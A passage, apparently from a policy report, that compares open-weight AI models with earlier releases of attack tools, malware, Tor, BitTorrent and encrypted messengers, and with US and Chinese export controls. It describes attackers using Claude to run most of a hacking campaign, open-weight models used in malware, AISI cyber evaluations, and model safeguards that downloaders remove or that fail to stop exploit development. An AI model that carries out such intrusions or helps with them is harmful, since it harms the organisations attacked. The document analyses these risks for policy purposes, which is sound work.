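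Chan expects that Chinese models will at first fall further behind American ones, and that the Chinese industry will then become less vulnerable as it moves to Huawei's chips. HarmonyOS would be a precedent for this. But China still can't make enough chips for training, and the consultant Paul Triolo considers 2027 the critical year for showing whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

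The rule applies equally to open and closed models and does not affect existing weights. It takes effect before training, when a foreign government can still delay an open-weight model, but it still depends on enforcement. The Commerce Department later added Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to the Entity List. A former official quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* thought the listing would have little effect in the form the department chose.

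### China's draft controls on weights

China has also begun to treat weights as something to control. In early July 2026, The Straits Times reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). On 17 July, Xi Jinping called for openness in a speech that some observers took as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi next raised the need for security and control.

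On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China forbids or restricts. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that met any one of three conditions, which the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the abandoned American rule.
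- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, but four, including Kimi K3, had met the second. The third could cover many more models, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't specify which one to use.

The treatment of such a model would depend on how it reached foreign users:

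| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the Chinese draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an app, a website or the developer's servers | No control |
| Installation on a foreign company's servers | Licence |
| Installation on the developer's own servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| First publication of the weights | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Weights that are already public | No control |

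China's commerce ministry says automatic licences would let exports go ahead practically as soon as a company reported them, according to the full text reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Under the draft, however, a Chinese developer would still have to report a covered model first, whereas the American exemption lets a developer take a model outside the export rules by publishing it, without asking anyone. The Chinese ministry could also later stop making approval automatic.

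The draft was still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns Chinese companies in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this duty covers licensing weights to foreign users and that the promised relief for open releases is not yet in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open releases within a week, according to a state media account cited in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of models, though it is not doing so.

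Some companies have already changed what they release. In November Alibaba introduced its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them. The draft export ban may not be the main reason for Alibaba's decision, since the company may also have wanted to charge for its best model, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

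### Spreading a technology or withholding it

Supporters of open release in both countries say it encourages foreigners to build on their country's technology. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. The American industry letter of July 2026 argued that leadership depends on how widely a country's AI spreads rather than on having the single best model.

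Android is the best software precedent, and it suggests that a country gains less influence from code than from the services around it. The United States had a hold over Huawei through Google's app store, not through the code Google published. Chinese weights spread easily because they come without such services, but this also leaves Beijing little to withdraw. The weights may still shape which tools developers learn and which chips those tools support, and a model's training can affect its answers about politics.

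Opponents answer that open release also arms rivals. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at a leading military institute, had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use but evidently did not prevent it. The model was old and weaker than China's own models, so the military probably gained little. Withholding a model weaker than China's Kimi K3 would likewise deny China almost nothing. The objection is much stronger against publishing a model better than any the rival has, because an American laboratory that published its best weights would give up its lead over China at once.

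### Depending on foreign code and on foreign weights

Some American officials fear that China is using cheap models to make American companies dependent on it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes a similar worry among Indian businesses about future releases and commercial terms. If a foreign supplier's government ordered an end to all dealings with India, the harm to an Indian business, such as a bank that had built its customer service on the supplier's technology, would depend on what the business already had.

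If the bank uses a closed model, the service stops that day, as it did for Anthropic's customers in June 2026. If it runs downloaded weights, the service continues and the bank can still fine-tune the model for new products, but after a year or two its competitors abroad will have much better models. If the bank depends on open-source code, its programmers can read and repair the code for as long as they like and replace it one part at a time, as Huawei replaced Android.

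India would have to pretrain a new base model to become equally independent of foreign weights. That takes data, skilled people and many advanced chips, which also come from abroad. Switzerland's Apertus shows that a small country can train its own base model, though not one near the frontier. Open weights therefore protect a country well against a sudden loss of service but do little to keep it from falling behind.

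Foreign models are also harder to check than foreign code. A ministry can have specialists read code for hidden functions, though they may miss one, as the XZ backdoor showed. With a model, they depend mostly on tests, which can't rule out behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as writing less secure code for a particular customer. The common fear that a Chinese model will send customers' data to China is less justified, since a model running on a bank's own servers doesn't have to send data there.

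Any one foreign model is also easier to replace than an operating system. The bank could switch models quickly, as DoorDash expected to do in most uses, as long as another supplier published something comparable. By late 2026, Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI all offered American open-weight models. A ban on Chinese weights would force companies to give up models that no foreign government can take away. It would not reduce the main risk, which is that most of the strongest open models come from one country and new ones may soon need its government's approval.

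## Public release of attack tools and malware code

Programs written to attack computer systems, or to test them by attacking them, are closer precedents for a model that can break into computers than most open-source software is. Criminals who run Linux, for example, use it much as everyone else does. Programmers have published attack programs since the 1990s to help defenders or to teach, and sometimes to hide their own part in a crime. Those releases caused disputes much like the present one over open weights, and researchers have measured some of the consequences.

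### SATAN, Metasploit and Mimikatz

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for well-known weaknesses and explained how to correct them. Intruders could also run it on other people's computers. Newspapers compared the release to handing out weapons, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics over it. The predicted wave of break-ins never came. SATAN found only weaknesses that were already public, and other programmers soon released free tools that detected its scans. But many administrators seem to have ignored it too. When Farmer surveyed about 1,700 prominent sites at the end of 1996, he judged that intruders could get into more than 60% of them.

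HD Moore first published Metasploit, a collection of exploits, in 2003. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to get into a system or take control of it. Companies pay penetration testers to attack their systems, and the testers use Metasploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous or that a repair has worked. Intruders use it too, including Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that Turla had been starting its intrusions with Metasploit for two years. If an attempt failed, the victim found only traces of a tool that anyone might have used.

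In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz, a tool that recovers passwords from the memory of a Windows computer that its user already controls. Delpy had reported the weakness to Microsoft, which saw little need to fix it because an intruder would already need control of the computer to exploit it. Microsoft made such theft harder in versions of Windows from 2013 onwards, probably because Delpy had published the tool. By then criminals and state hackers had adopted Mimikatz, and companies with older versions of Windows stayed exposed for years.

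### Hidden Tear

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. In August 2015 the Turkish researcher Utku Sen published a simple example, Hidden Tear, on GitHub as teaching material. He warned people not to misuse it and deliberately left its encryption weak so that he could recover victims' files if anyone did. Criminals soon used it, and his precaution worked against the early copies. But anyone with the code could fix the weakness, and dozens of variants followed.

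Sen built a backdoor into a second project, EDA2, that gave him access to the server where criminals would store their victims' keys. In January 2016 a group used EDA2 to make ransomware called Magic and kept the keys with a free hosting company. The company closed the account, and the keys were lost before Sen could retrieve them. He then withdrew the project. Safeguards built into an open-weight model can also fail after release, because anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals.

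### Mirai before and after its publication

Mirai is malware that took over home routers, security cameras and video recorders whose owners had never changed the factory password. Its operators used these devices as a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that can flood a website with traffic until it fails. On 30 September 2016, after several record-breaking attacks, one of Mirai's creators published its source code on a hackers' forum. Prosecutors later said he wanted other people to have the code so that possessing it would not incriminate him.

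*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) measured the botnet's growth from August 2016 to February 2017. The researchers watched 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's scans, which had a recognisable feature, and counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour. They also collected more than 1,000 samples of the malware, partly with honeypots, which are computers set up as bait.

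| Period | Devices infected with Mirai |
|---|---|
| First 20 hours, August 2016 | about 65,000 |
| September 2016, before publication | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000, briefly |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

The botnet had therefore grown very large before anyone else had the code. Publication mainly increased the number of people who could run one. The researchers found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure and competed for the same vulnerable devices. The group behind the original attacks dominated in late September and early October, but newer ones overtook it in mid-October. On 21 October, one of the newer groups attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. In late November, another operator added a way into a different kind of router, which caused the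 peak in infections and cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that publication caused all of this, and eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* notes that Mirai already had several variants before the code was published. Still, later events suggest that publication let less skilled people build botnets. In 2018 the security company Avast described inexperienced hackers who made minor changes to the original code, built botnets with it and in some cases rented them out.

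Mirai also declined, although nobody withdrew the code. Deutsche Telekom patched its routers quickly, and infections on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5% between September and February, which Antonakakis and colleagues take as a sign that some network operators had acted.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, and kept the flaw secret for years. After learning that someone had stolen the exploit, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May the ransomware WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, disrupting roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

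In June Russian military hackers used EternalBlue and a version of Mimikatz in NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. Fully patched computers were safe from WannaCry, but NotPetya could spread to them using passwords it had taken from other computers on the same network.

Supporters of openness can fairly say that secrecy failed in the case of EternalBlue, since the NSA didn't tell Microsoft about the Windows flaw it exploited until after the tool was stolen, which left everyone's Windows machines vulnerable. Closed AI models can be stolen too. If someone steals and publishes a company's weights, the effect is much the same as if the company had published them, except that nobody has had time to prepare. Microsoft could write a patch because EternalBlue depended on one flaw, but no such patch would undo the release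 of a model's weights.

### What the disclosure studies measured

Economists began to study disclosure in the 2000s. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) found that when a flaw became public, its vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the best evidence that publicity forces companies to act, as Microsoft did over Mimikatz. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used honeypots to study how attackers responded. Attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until someone published it, then fell rapidly. But when a patch revealed a previously unknown flaw, it showed attackers where to look, and attacks jumped before gradually declining.

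These studies concern information about flaws. An exploit gives an attacker more because it is a working way to use a flaw. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) examined exploits with data from nearly 500 organisations and almost 60,000 flaws registered since 2017. Kenna sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, and it commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to do the analysis.

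When exploit code appeared before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch appeared first. A previous study of 473 flaws, which Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* summarises, had put the difference at 47 days. The larger number doesn't mean that attackers had become faster, because the gap grows with the length of the period studied. Cyentia then tested three explanations:

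1. Early exploit code might make owners repair their systems sooner, which would help defenders. In fact they took slightly longer, 63 days on average against 53.
2. It might only make attacks easier to detect, so that they seemed to start earlier. But security companies produced the rules for detecting attacks more slowly when the exploit came first.
3. It might help attackers. Among flaws that attackers used at all, those with public exploit code saw about 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

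Cyentia concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that publishing them at any time may do the same. The first conclusion is fairly convincing, but the second is weaker. Of the flaws in the data, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had been attacked and 1.3% were in both groups. Attackers had attacked 20% of the flaws with public exploit code (1.3 ÷ 6.5) and about 2.6% of those without (2.4 ÷ 93.5). Some of that eightfold difference would exist even if nobody published exploits, because a serious flaw in a popular program attracts both researchers and criminals.

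The results are compatible with the economists' finding, because news of a flaw puts pressure on the company that has to write the patch, while exploit code puts pressure on the thousands of organisations that have to install the patch. Those organisations don't seem to install patches any faster when exploit code is public.

### The practitioners' dispute and GitHub's policy

Security professionals have argued over public attack tools for decades. Litvak (2020), in *VB2020*, sets out both positions. Critics, who tend to work in defence, say that free tools arm attackers and save them the work of developing their own. Supporters say that the tools help defenders learn how attacks work, keep penetration testers up to date and bring new people into an understaffed profession. Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, found very little evidence for either view and tried to supply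 some.

He took 80 public projects and searched for pieces of their code in thousands of malware samples that other companies had already attributed to known attackers. He added 29 script-based tools from published reports. Attackers at every level, from ransomware gangs to government agencies, used public code. They most often took libraries that help malware avoid detection and tools for controlling a computer remotely. The least skilled copied code without understanding it and sometimes left in text that gave them away, while the most capable built public components into their own tools.

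Litvak's map shows that attackers use these tools, but not what they would have done without them or how much the tools benefit defenders. He told The Daily Swig that he doubted the value of publishing complete remote-control tools, which provide most of what an intruder needs. But attackers' reuse of code also helped Intezer detect them, because reused code is difficult to disguise. By searching for it, the company found tools used by Lazarus, a North Korean group, that security products had almost entirely missed.

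GitHub had to choose between the two positions in March 2021, when a researcher uploaded exploit code for flaws in Microsoft's email server Exchange. Chinese state hackers were already attacking Exchange through these flaws, and GitHub removed the code. Microsoft owns GitHub, so critics suspected that the company was protecting its own product. According to The Hacker News (2021), this criticism led to a new policy, which GitHub published as a draft in April. Security researchers disliked the draft, SecurityWeek reported, and GitHub rewrote parts of it.

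GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced the final version of the policy in June. The policy explicitly permits "dual-use" research, which can serve attack or defence, and GitHub assumes that people who post it mean well. GitHub may restrict a project that attackers are using to deliver malware in an ongoing attack, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and it offers an appeal. Under the current text, restrictions are temporary where possible and aren't meant to remove every copy permanently. The policy therefore allows code to be shared for study until someone uses GitHub itself to carry out an attack.

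### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In 2019, OpenAI released the weights of its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse, and it borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version. One of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before they publish a flaw, while OpenAI was waiting several months. But the delay is useful in software because it gives the vendor time to write a patch, and nobody was writing one for GPT-2.

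Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use this example, among others, to argue that AI researchers had imported conclusions from software without checking whether the reasons for them still held. In their framework, which Seger and colleagues borrowed, publication helps attackers if they can apply the knowledge and couldn't easily have obtained it otherwise. It helps defenders if they also lacked the knowledge, enough people will work on a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can spread easily. Moderately skilled attackers gain the most, because experts could have discovered the knowledge themselves and beginners can't apply it. Ready-made exploit code allows beginners to benefit too.

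The framework favours publishing an ordinary software flaw, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Its example of a hazard with no patch is a weakness in mechanical locks, published in 2003 by Matt Blaze, who had also found the flaw in the Clipper chip. Many offices and apartment buildings have a master key that opens every door, and Blaze showed that someone with a key to one room could work out the master key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy except to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication was normal in computer security, Blaze's field, but a building's owner can't fix a lock by downloading a patch. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus can be worse still, because some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine despite decades of research.

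The same questions give a mixed answer for an open-weight model that is good at breaking into computers:

| Question | Flaw in a web browser | Master-keyed locks | Open-weight model with cyber skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers get it anyway? | Often, since many people search for flaws | Some could | Only by using, stealing or training a comparable model |
| Can they apply it? | With skill, or with ready-made exploit code | With modest skill | Yes, and the model supplies some of the skill |
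| Does a fix exist? | Yes, often within weeks | Only a different kind of lock | For most flaws the model finds, but not for the model |
| How does the fix spread? | Mostly by automatic update | By hand, building by building | One flaw at a time, when each owner installs the patch |

Shevlane and Dafoe worried most about AI that exploits human habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone, because these habits can't be patched like software. By that standard, hacking is one of the more manageable misuses of AI, since software flaws can usually be fixed. They also reject the common defence that somebody else will publish soon anyway. They argue that researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow, because otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. This advice is harder to apply to weights than to academic papers, since the developers are rival companies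 in rival countries, and an American company that holds back has no assurance that Moonshot will do the same.

### A tool for one step, a model for many

Each program in this history did a limited job. EternalBlue got its user into computers with one particular flaw, and Mimikatz was useful only to someone already inside a Windows machine. The intruder still had to decide what to attack, choose a tool for each stage, understand the result and try something else when a stage failed. This need for judgement limited the damage that a beginner with Metasploit could do. Patches worked so well against exploits because an exploit is useless on a machine without the flaw it was written for.

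A capable model can supply some of that judgement. It can read an unfamiliar error message, change its plan and write new code where the old code doesn't work. This ability to adapt is the main difference between publishing a capable model and publishing attack code. If a patch closes one route into a system, the model can look for another.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. They relied mostly on open-source security testing tools that had been public for years. Claude ran the tools and interpreted the results, doing 80% to 90% of the work by Anthropic's estimate, while people stepped in for a few decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic could see all this because Claude runs on servers it controls. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their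 own machines, nobody outside the group could have observed it in this way.

A model must be reliable to complete a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a model completes each with a probability of 95%, it will finish all of them about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it will finish about 72% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how a small improvement can turn an unreliable model into a useful one.

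### The cyber lag of open-weight models

The number 32 comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the institute published AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the gap. The testers used two kinds of task:

- On 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.
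- In a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where an attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for most of 2025. It thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models, because the testers didn't try to get the most out of them. But the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected bank. The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

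The lag may not stay this short. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match them as quickly. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months is also consistent with the gap having stopped narrowing.

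### Documented misuse of open-weight models

The known cases from the first years of open-weight models are modest. In 2023 criminals could subscribe to WormGPT, a chatbot for writing fraudulent emails and malware. Its seller reportedly based it on GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware called LameHug that used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands while it ran. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. LameHug reached Qwen through Hugging Face's servers, so the company could still have cut off its access.

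A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first ransomware powered by AI. It used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss to write its code during an attack. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had uploaded it to a malware-scanning site while testing it. Like Hidden Tear, it began as a demonstration, but nobody is known to have attacked a real victim with it.

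None of these cases approaches WannaCry, but they are weak evidence that open weights are safe, because the open models of that time were much less capable than GLM-5.2 and misuse on a private machine leaves few signs that a model was involved. Developers of closed models publish regular reports of misuse largely because they can see it. A simple count of reported cases will therefore make closed models look worse than they are compared with open ones.

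### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models. AISLE used AI to find the 12 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used program. Defenders also have some advantages over intruders. A software company can search its complete source code before it releases a product, while attackers often have only the compiled version. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open weights. A hospital that runs its own model can examine its systems without sending details of their weaknesses to an outside company, and the model's developer can't withdraw the model partway through.

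Open weights help some defenders much more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies whose own AI researchers are likely to discover a useful idea on their own. Google hardly needs Kimi K3 to search Chrome for flaws. A volunteer who maintains a compression library may need it badly, especially if closed developers give their strongest cyber models only to selected customers, and a rule against open weights would hurt that volunteer. But finding flaws doesn't get patches installed. WannaCry spread through computers whose owners had had two months to install the patch.

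This is why AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar open models appear. How much they can do in that time depends partly on whose software they run. Kenna Security found that organisations closed half of the flaws in Google and Microsoft products within about 22 days, helped by automatic updates, but took around 900 days for Linux and SAP's business software. When a patch came before any exploit code, half of the flaws were closed within 97 days. At that rate, about 42% of vulnerable systems would still be exposed four months after a flaw was published in the CVE list, and 22% after seven months.

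## How societies dealt with misuse of Tor, BitTorrent and encrypted messengers

A patch could fix most published exploits, but not the misuse of Tor, BitTorrent or encrypted messengers, because these tools worked as designed when criminals used them. Governments never managed to withdraw them either, since the programs or their protocols were public. Societies coped anyway, as supporters of open weights can fairly point out. But most of the ways they coped depended on a network, a company or a second person, and someone who runs a model on a private computer may need none of these.

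### Tor and its hidden sites

Tor is a free program for browsing the web anonymously. It wraps each request in three layers of encryption and sends it through three relays, which are computers run mostly by volunteers. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only the address of the next stop. The operator of the first relay can see who the user is, and the operator of the last can see which site they want, but neither can see both. Tor also carries hidden sites, whose location stays secret. People in Iran or China use Tor to read blocked news, while others use it to sell drugs or exchange images of child abuse.

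*The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) estimates how many Tor users have harmful purposes by measuring the share who went to hidden sites instead of ordinary websites. It calculates this share for each country, using data collected from Tor's entry relays during most of 2019. On an average day the share was about 6.7% overall, 7.8% in countries that the organisation Freedom House rates as free, and 4.8% in those it rates as not free. Estimates of Tor's daily users at the time ranged from 2 million to 8 million, so 6.7% would be very roughly 134,000 to 536,000 people.

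A visit to a hidden site is a crude sign of harm, because the New York Times and the BBC run hidden sites for readers in censored countries, and a fraudster can use Tor to rob an ordinary online shop. Lindner replies in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that the paper acknowledges this, but that only the wilfully naive would deny that most hidden-site traffic goes to harmful content. Owenson had faced a similar dispute over an earlier finding that 80% of such traffic went to child abuse sites. SC Media's *Tor creators debate research* quotes the objection that the earlier study counted requests, so a person who opened 100 hidden sites for a second each counted 100 times as much as one who spent hours on a single site. The 2020 study avoided this problem by counting users.

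The share of Tor users who visit hidden sites may be higher in free countries because people under censorship have more good reasons to use Tor, not because free countries have more criminals. Suppose that 78 people visit hidden sites in each of two countries. If the free country has 1,000 Tor users, those 78 are 7.8% of them. If censorship drives 1,625 people to Tor in the other country, 78 is only 4.8%. Either way, as Lindner argues, a disproportionate share of Tor's benefits goes to people under repressive governments, while more of the harm occurs in rich, free countries.

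### What market closures achieved

Silk Road, the first modern drug market on Tor, opened in 2011, and the FBI closed it in 2013. *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions to follow 31 such markets until July 2019. Twenty-four of them closed. Police raids ended nine, the owners of twelve ran off with their customers' money, and three shut voluntarily. After a closure, total trade across the markets recovered within nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. Customers who moved to another market had typically traded ten times as much as those who did not, and about two thirds of them chose the same new market, usually the largest.

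The closures mostly deterred occasional customers. We can't tell from the data how big the trade would have become if the police had left Silk Road alone. *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, a page from the UN drugs and crime office (UNODC), cites an estimate of $2.5 billion in sales for 2025. The 31 markets had received $1.99 billion in eight years, so the trade is probably much larger now, although the two figures come from different methods. Dark web sales are still a minority of the whole drug trade, according to *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion*.

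Police rarely had to break Tor itself to identify people. In June 2025 they closed Archetyp, a market with more than half a million users and over 17,000 listings, according to GI-TOC's *An archetypal drug market*. Reuters' *Dark web drug market busted by European and U.S. authorities* reports that they arrested its administrator in Barcelona and took its servers in the Netherlands offline. In 2017 Dutch police secretly ran a market called Hansa for almost a month. During that time the FBI closed AlphaBay, a larger rival, and many of its customers moved to Hansa, where the police collected their delivery addresses.

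Investigators used similar methods against child abuse. In 2018 they followed Bitcoin payments to the South Korean owner of the site Welcome to Video, and police around the world then arrested more than 300 of its users and rescued at least 23 children. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* describes how Brazilian police watched an abuse forum on Tor from 2014 to 2016. After reports in 2024 that police had identified a user of an outdated chat program, isabela and pavel (2024) wrote for the Tor Project in *Is Tor still safe to use?* that the network remained healthy.

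None of this removed the material. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* reports that a 2013 survey found it on 206 of 1,171 hidden sites, and that the survey's researchers wanted an end to support for developing hidden sites. Developers kept working on them, and later surveys found the same problem. Democratic governments in effect accepted the abuse of Tor along with its benefits, and the children in the images had no say in that decision.

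### BitTorrent, lawsuits and streaming

BitTorrent, released by Bram Cohen in 2001, lets people copy large files without a central server. A publisher divides a file into pieces and lists a digital fingerprint for each. Every downloader fetches pieces from other downloaders, checks them against the fingerprints and passes them on, so a popular file becomes easier to get. Linux distributors use BitTorrent to spend less on servers, but film and music companies feared that piracy would reduce their sales. They had some reason to, since a review for WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, counted 18 studies that found piracy reduced sales and three that found no effect.

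Record companies first sued users. From 2003 to 2008 they sued or threatened to sue some 35,000 Americans, mostly for using file-sharing programs older than BitTorrent. They could find these people easily because file-sharers can see each other's internet addresses. One jury ordered a Minnesota woman, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, to pay $1.92 million for sharing 24 songs, though the courts later cut the amount to $222,000. The campaign ruined a few people and made the companies hated, but it didn't stop file-sharing.

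Blocking pirate sites had a measurable effect only when many sites were blocked. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2019), Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang studied British court orders that made internet providers block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. They compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little, before and after each block. They found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone only sent its users to other pirate sites and to services that get around blocks. The 2014 blocks reduced piracy and raised visits to paid streaming sites by 7% to 12% among users of the blocked sites. They think blocking many sites works because it takes people more effort to find pirated content and learn how to get it.

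Smith, Danaher and Telang warn in *Website Blocking Revisited* that returns could diminish, since the remaining pirates may be more scattered or less willing to pay. The film industry had a stake in these results, and Danaher, Smith and Telang (2015) disclosed that their research centre received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, though they said the association had no control over the work.

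Cheap legal streaming probably reduced piracy more than lawsuits or blocks did. American revenue from recorded music fell from about $14.6 billion in 1999 to under $7 billion in 2014. It passed its old peak in 2021, before adjusting for inflation, with more than four fifths of the money coming from streaming. Most people had only wanted the music, so a convenient subscription satisfied them. Film and television companies spread their catalogues over many subscriptions and had less success. Streaming never made up the income that musicians, shops and studios had lost over about 15 years.

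### Encrypted phones and Telegram

End-to-end encrypted messengers such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt each message on the sender's phone with a key that the company does not have. Users automatically get the protection that PGP offered in the 1990s. Police feared that they would lose sight of organised crime, but in one respect they came to see more of it.

Serious criminals distrusted ordinary apps and bought special phones. One provider, EncroChat, had about 60,000 users when French police put malware on its phones in the spring of 2020 and copied messages before encryption or after decryption. By June 2023 this had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Belgian, French and Dutch police read the messages of a similar service, Sky ECC, in early 2021. The FBI ran its own service, ANOM, through an informant. ANOM's roughly 12,000 phones sent a copy of every message to the police, who had arrested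 more than 800 people by June 2021.

Police could justify reading everything on these services because they believed that almost everyone who bought the phones was a criminal. The same operation against WhatsApp would expose the messages of billions of people. Governments have instead put pressure on the companies that run mass-market services. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and prosecutors accused him of complicity in crimes on the platform. Ordinary Telegram chats are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company could have removed material and identified users. A month after the arrest, Telegram announced that it would give authorities suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests.

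### Demands for scanning in the EU and Britain

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to search for child abuse material. Encrypted services can't read messages in transit, so the phone would have to check them before encryption, which is called client-side scanning. Mondaq's *Chat Control*, titled after critics' name for the proposal, recounts how the European Parliament excluded encrypted messages from its position in 2023. In October 2025 Denmark, then leading the member states' negotiations, proposed dropping mandatory scanning.

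A temporary law had meanwhile let companies scan messages voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026 after Parliament refused by one vote to extend it, but it returned in July. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension* (2026) explains that rejection needed 361 votes. The revived law runs until April 2028 and excludes encrypted messages. It also bans client-side scanning, which the old law had allowed, according to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*.

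Negotiators have provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law too. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that in late November they still disagreed about how far voluntary scanning of other messages should go, with another round of talks due on 8 December. Parliament insists on targeted searches with a judge's approval, while the Commission and the member states do not (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026). According to internal records summarised in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, the member states' own lawyers consider it unlawful to scan everyone's communications without suspicion.

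Britain has pushed harder. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator require scanning technology, though ministers promised not to use that power on encrypted messages until scanning them is technically feasible. In early 2025 the government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the feature from British customers instead of weakening it. American officials objected, and that autumn the press reported a second order limited to British users. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* (2026) calls for software on teenagers' phones that blocks nude images, which would protect a child without giving anyone else access to the messages.

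### What still works against a private model

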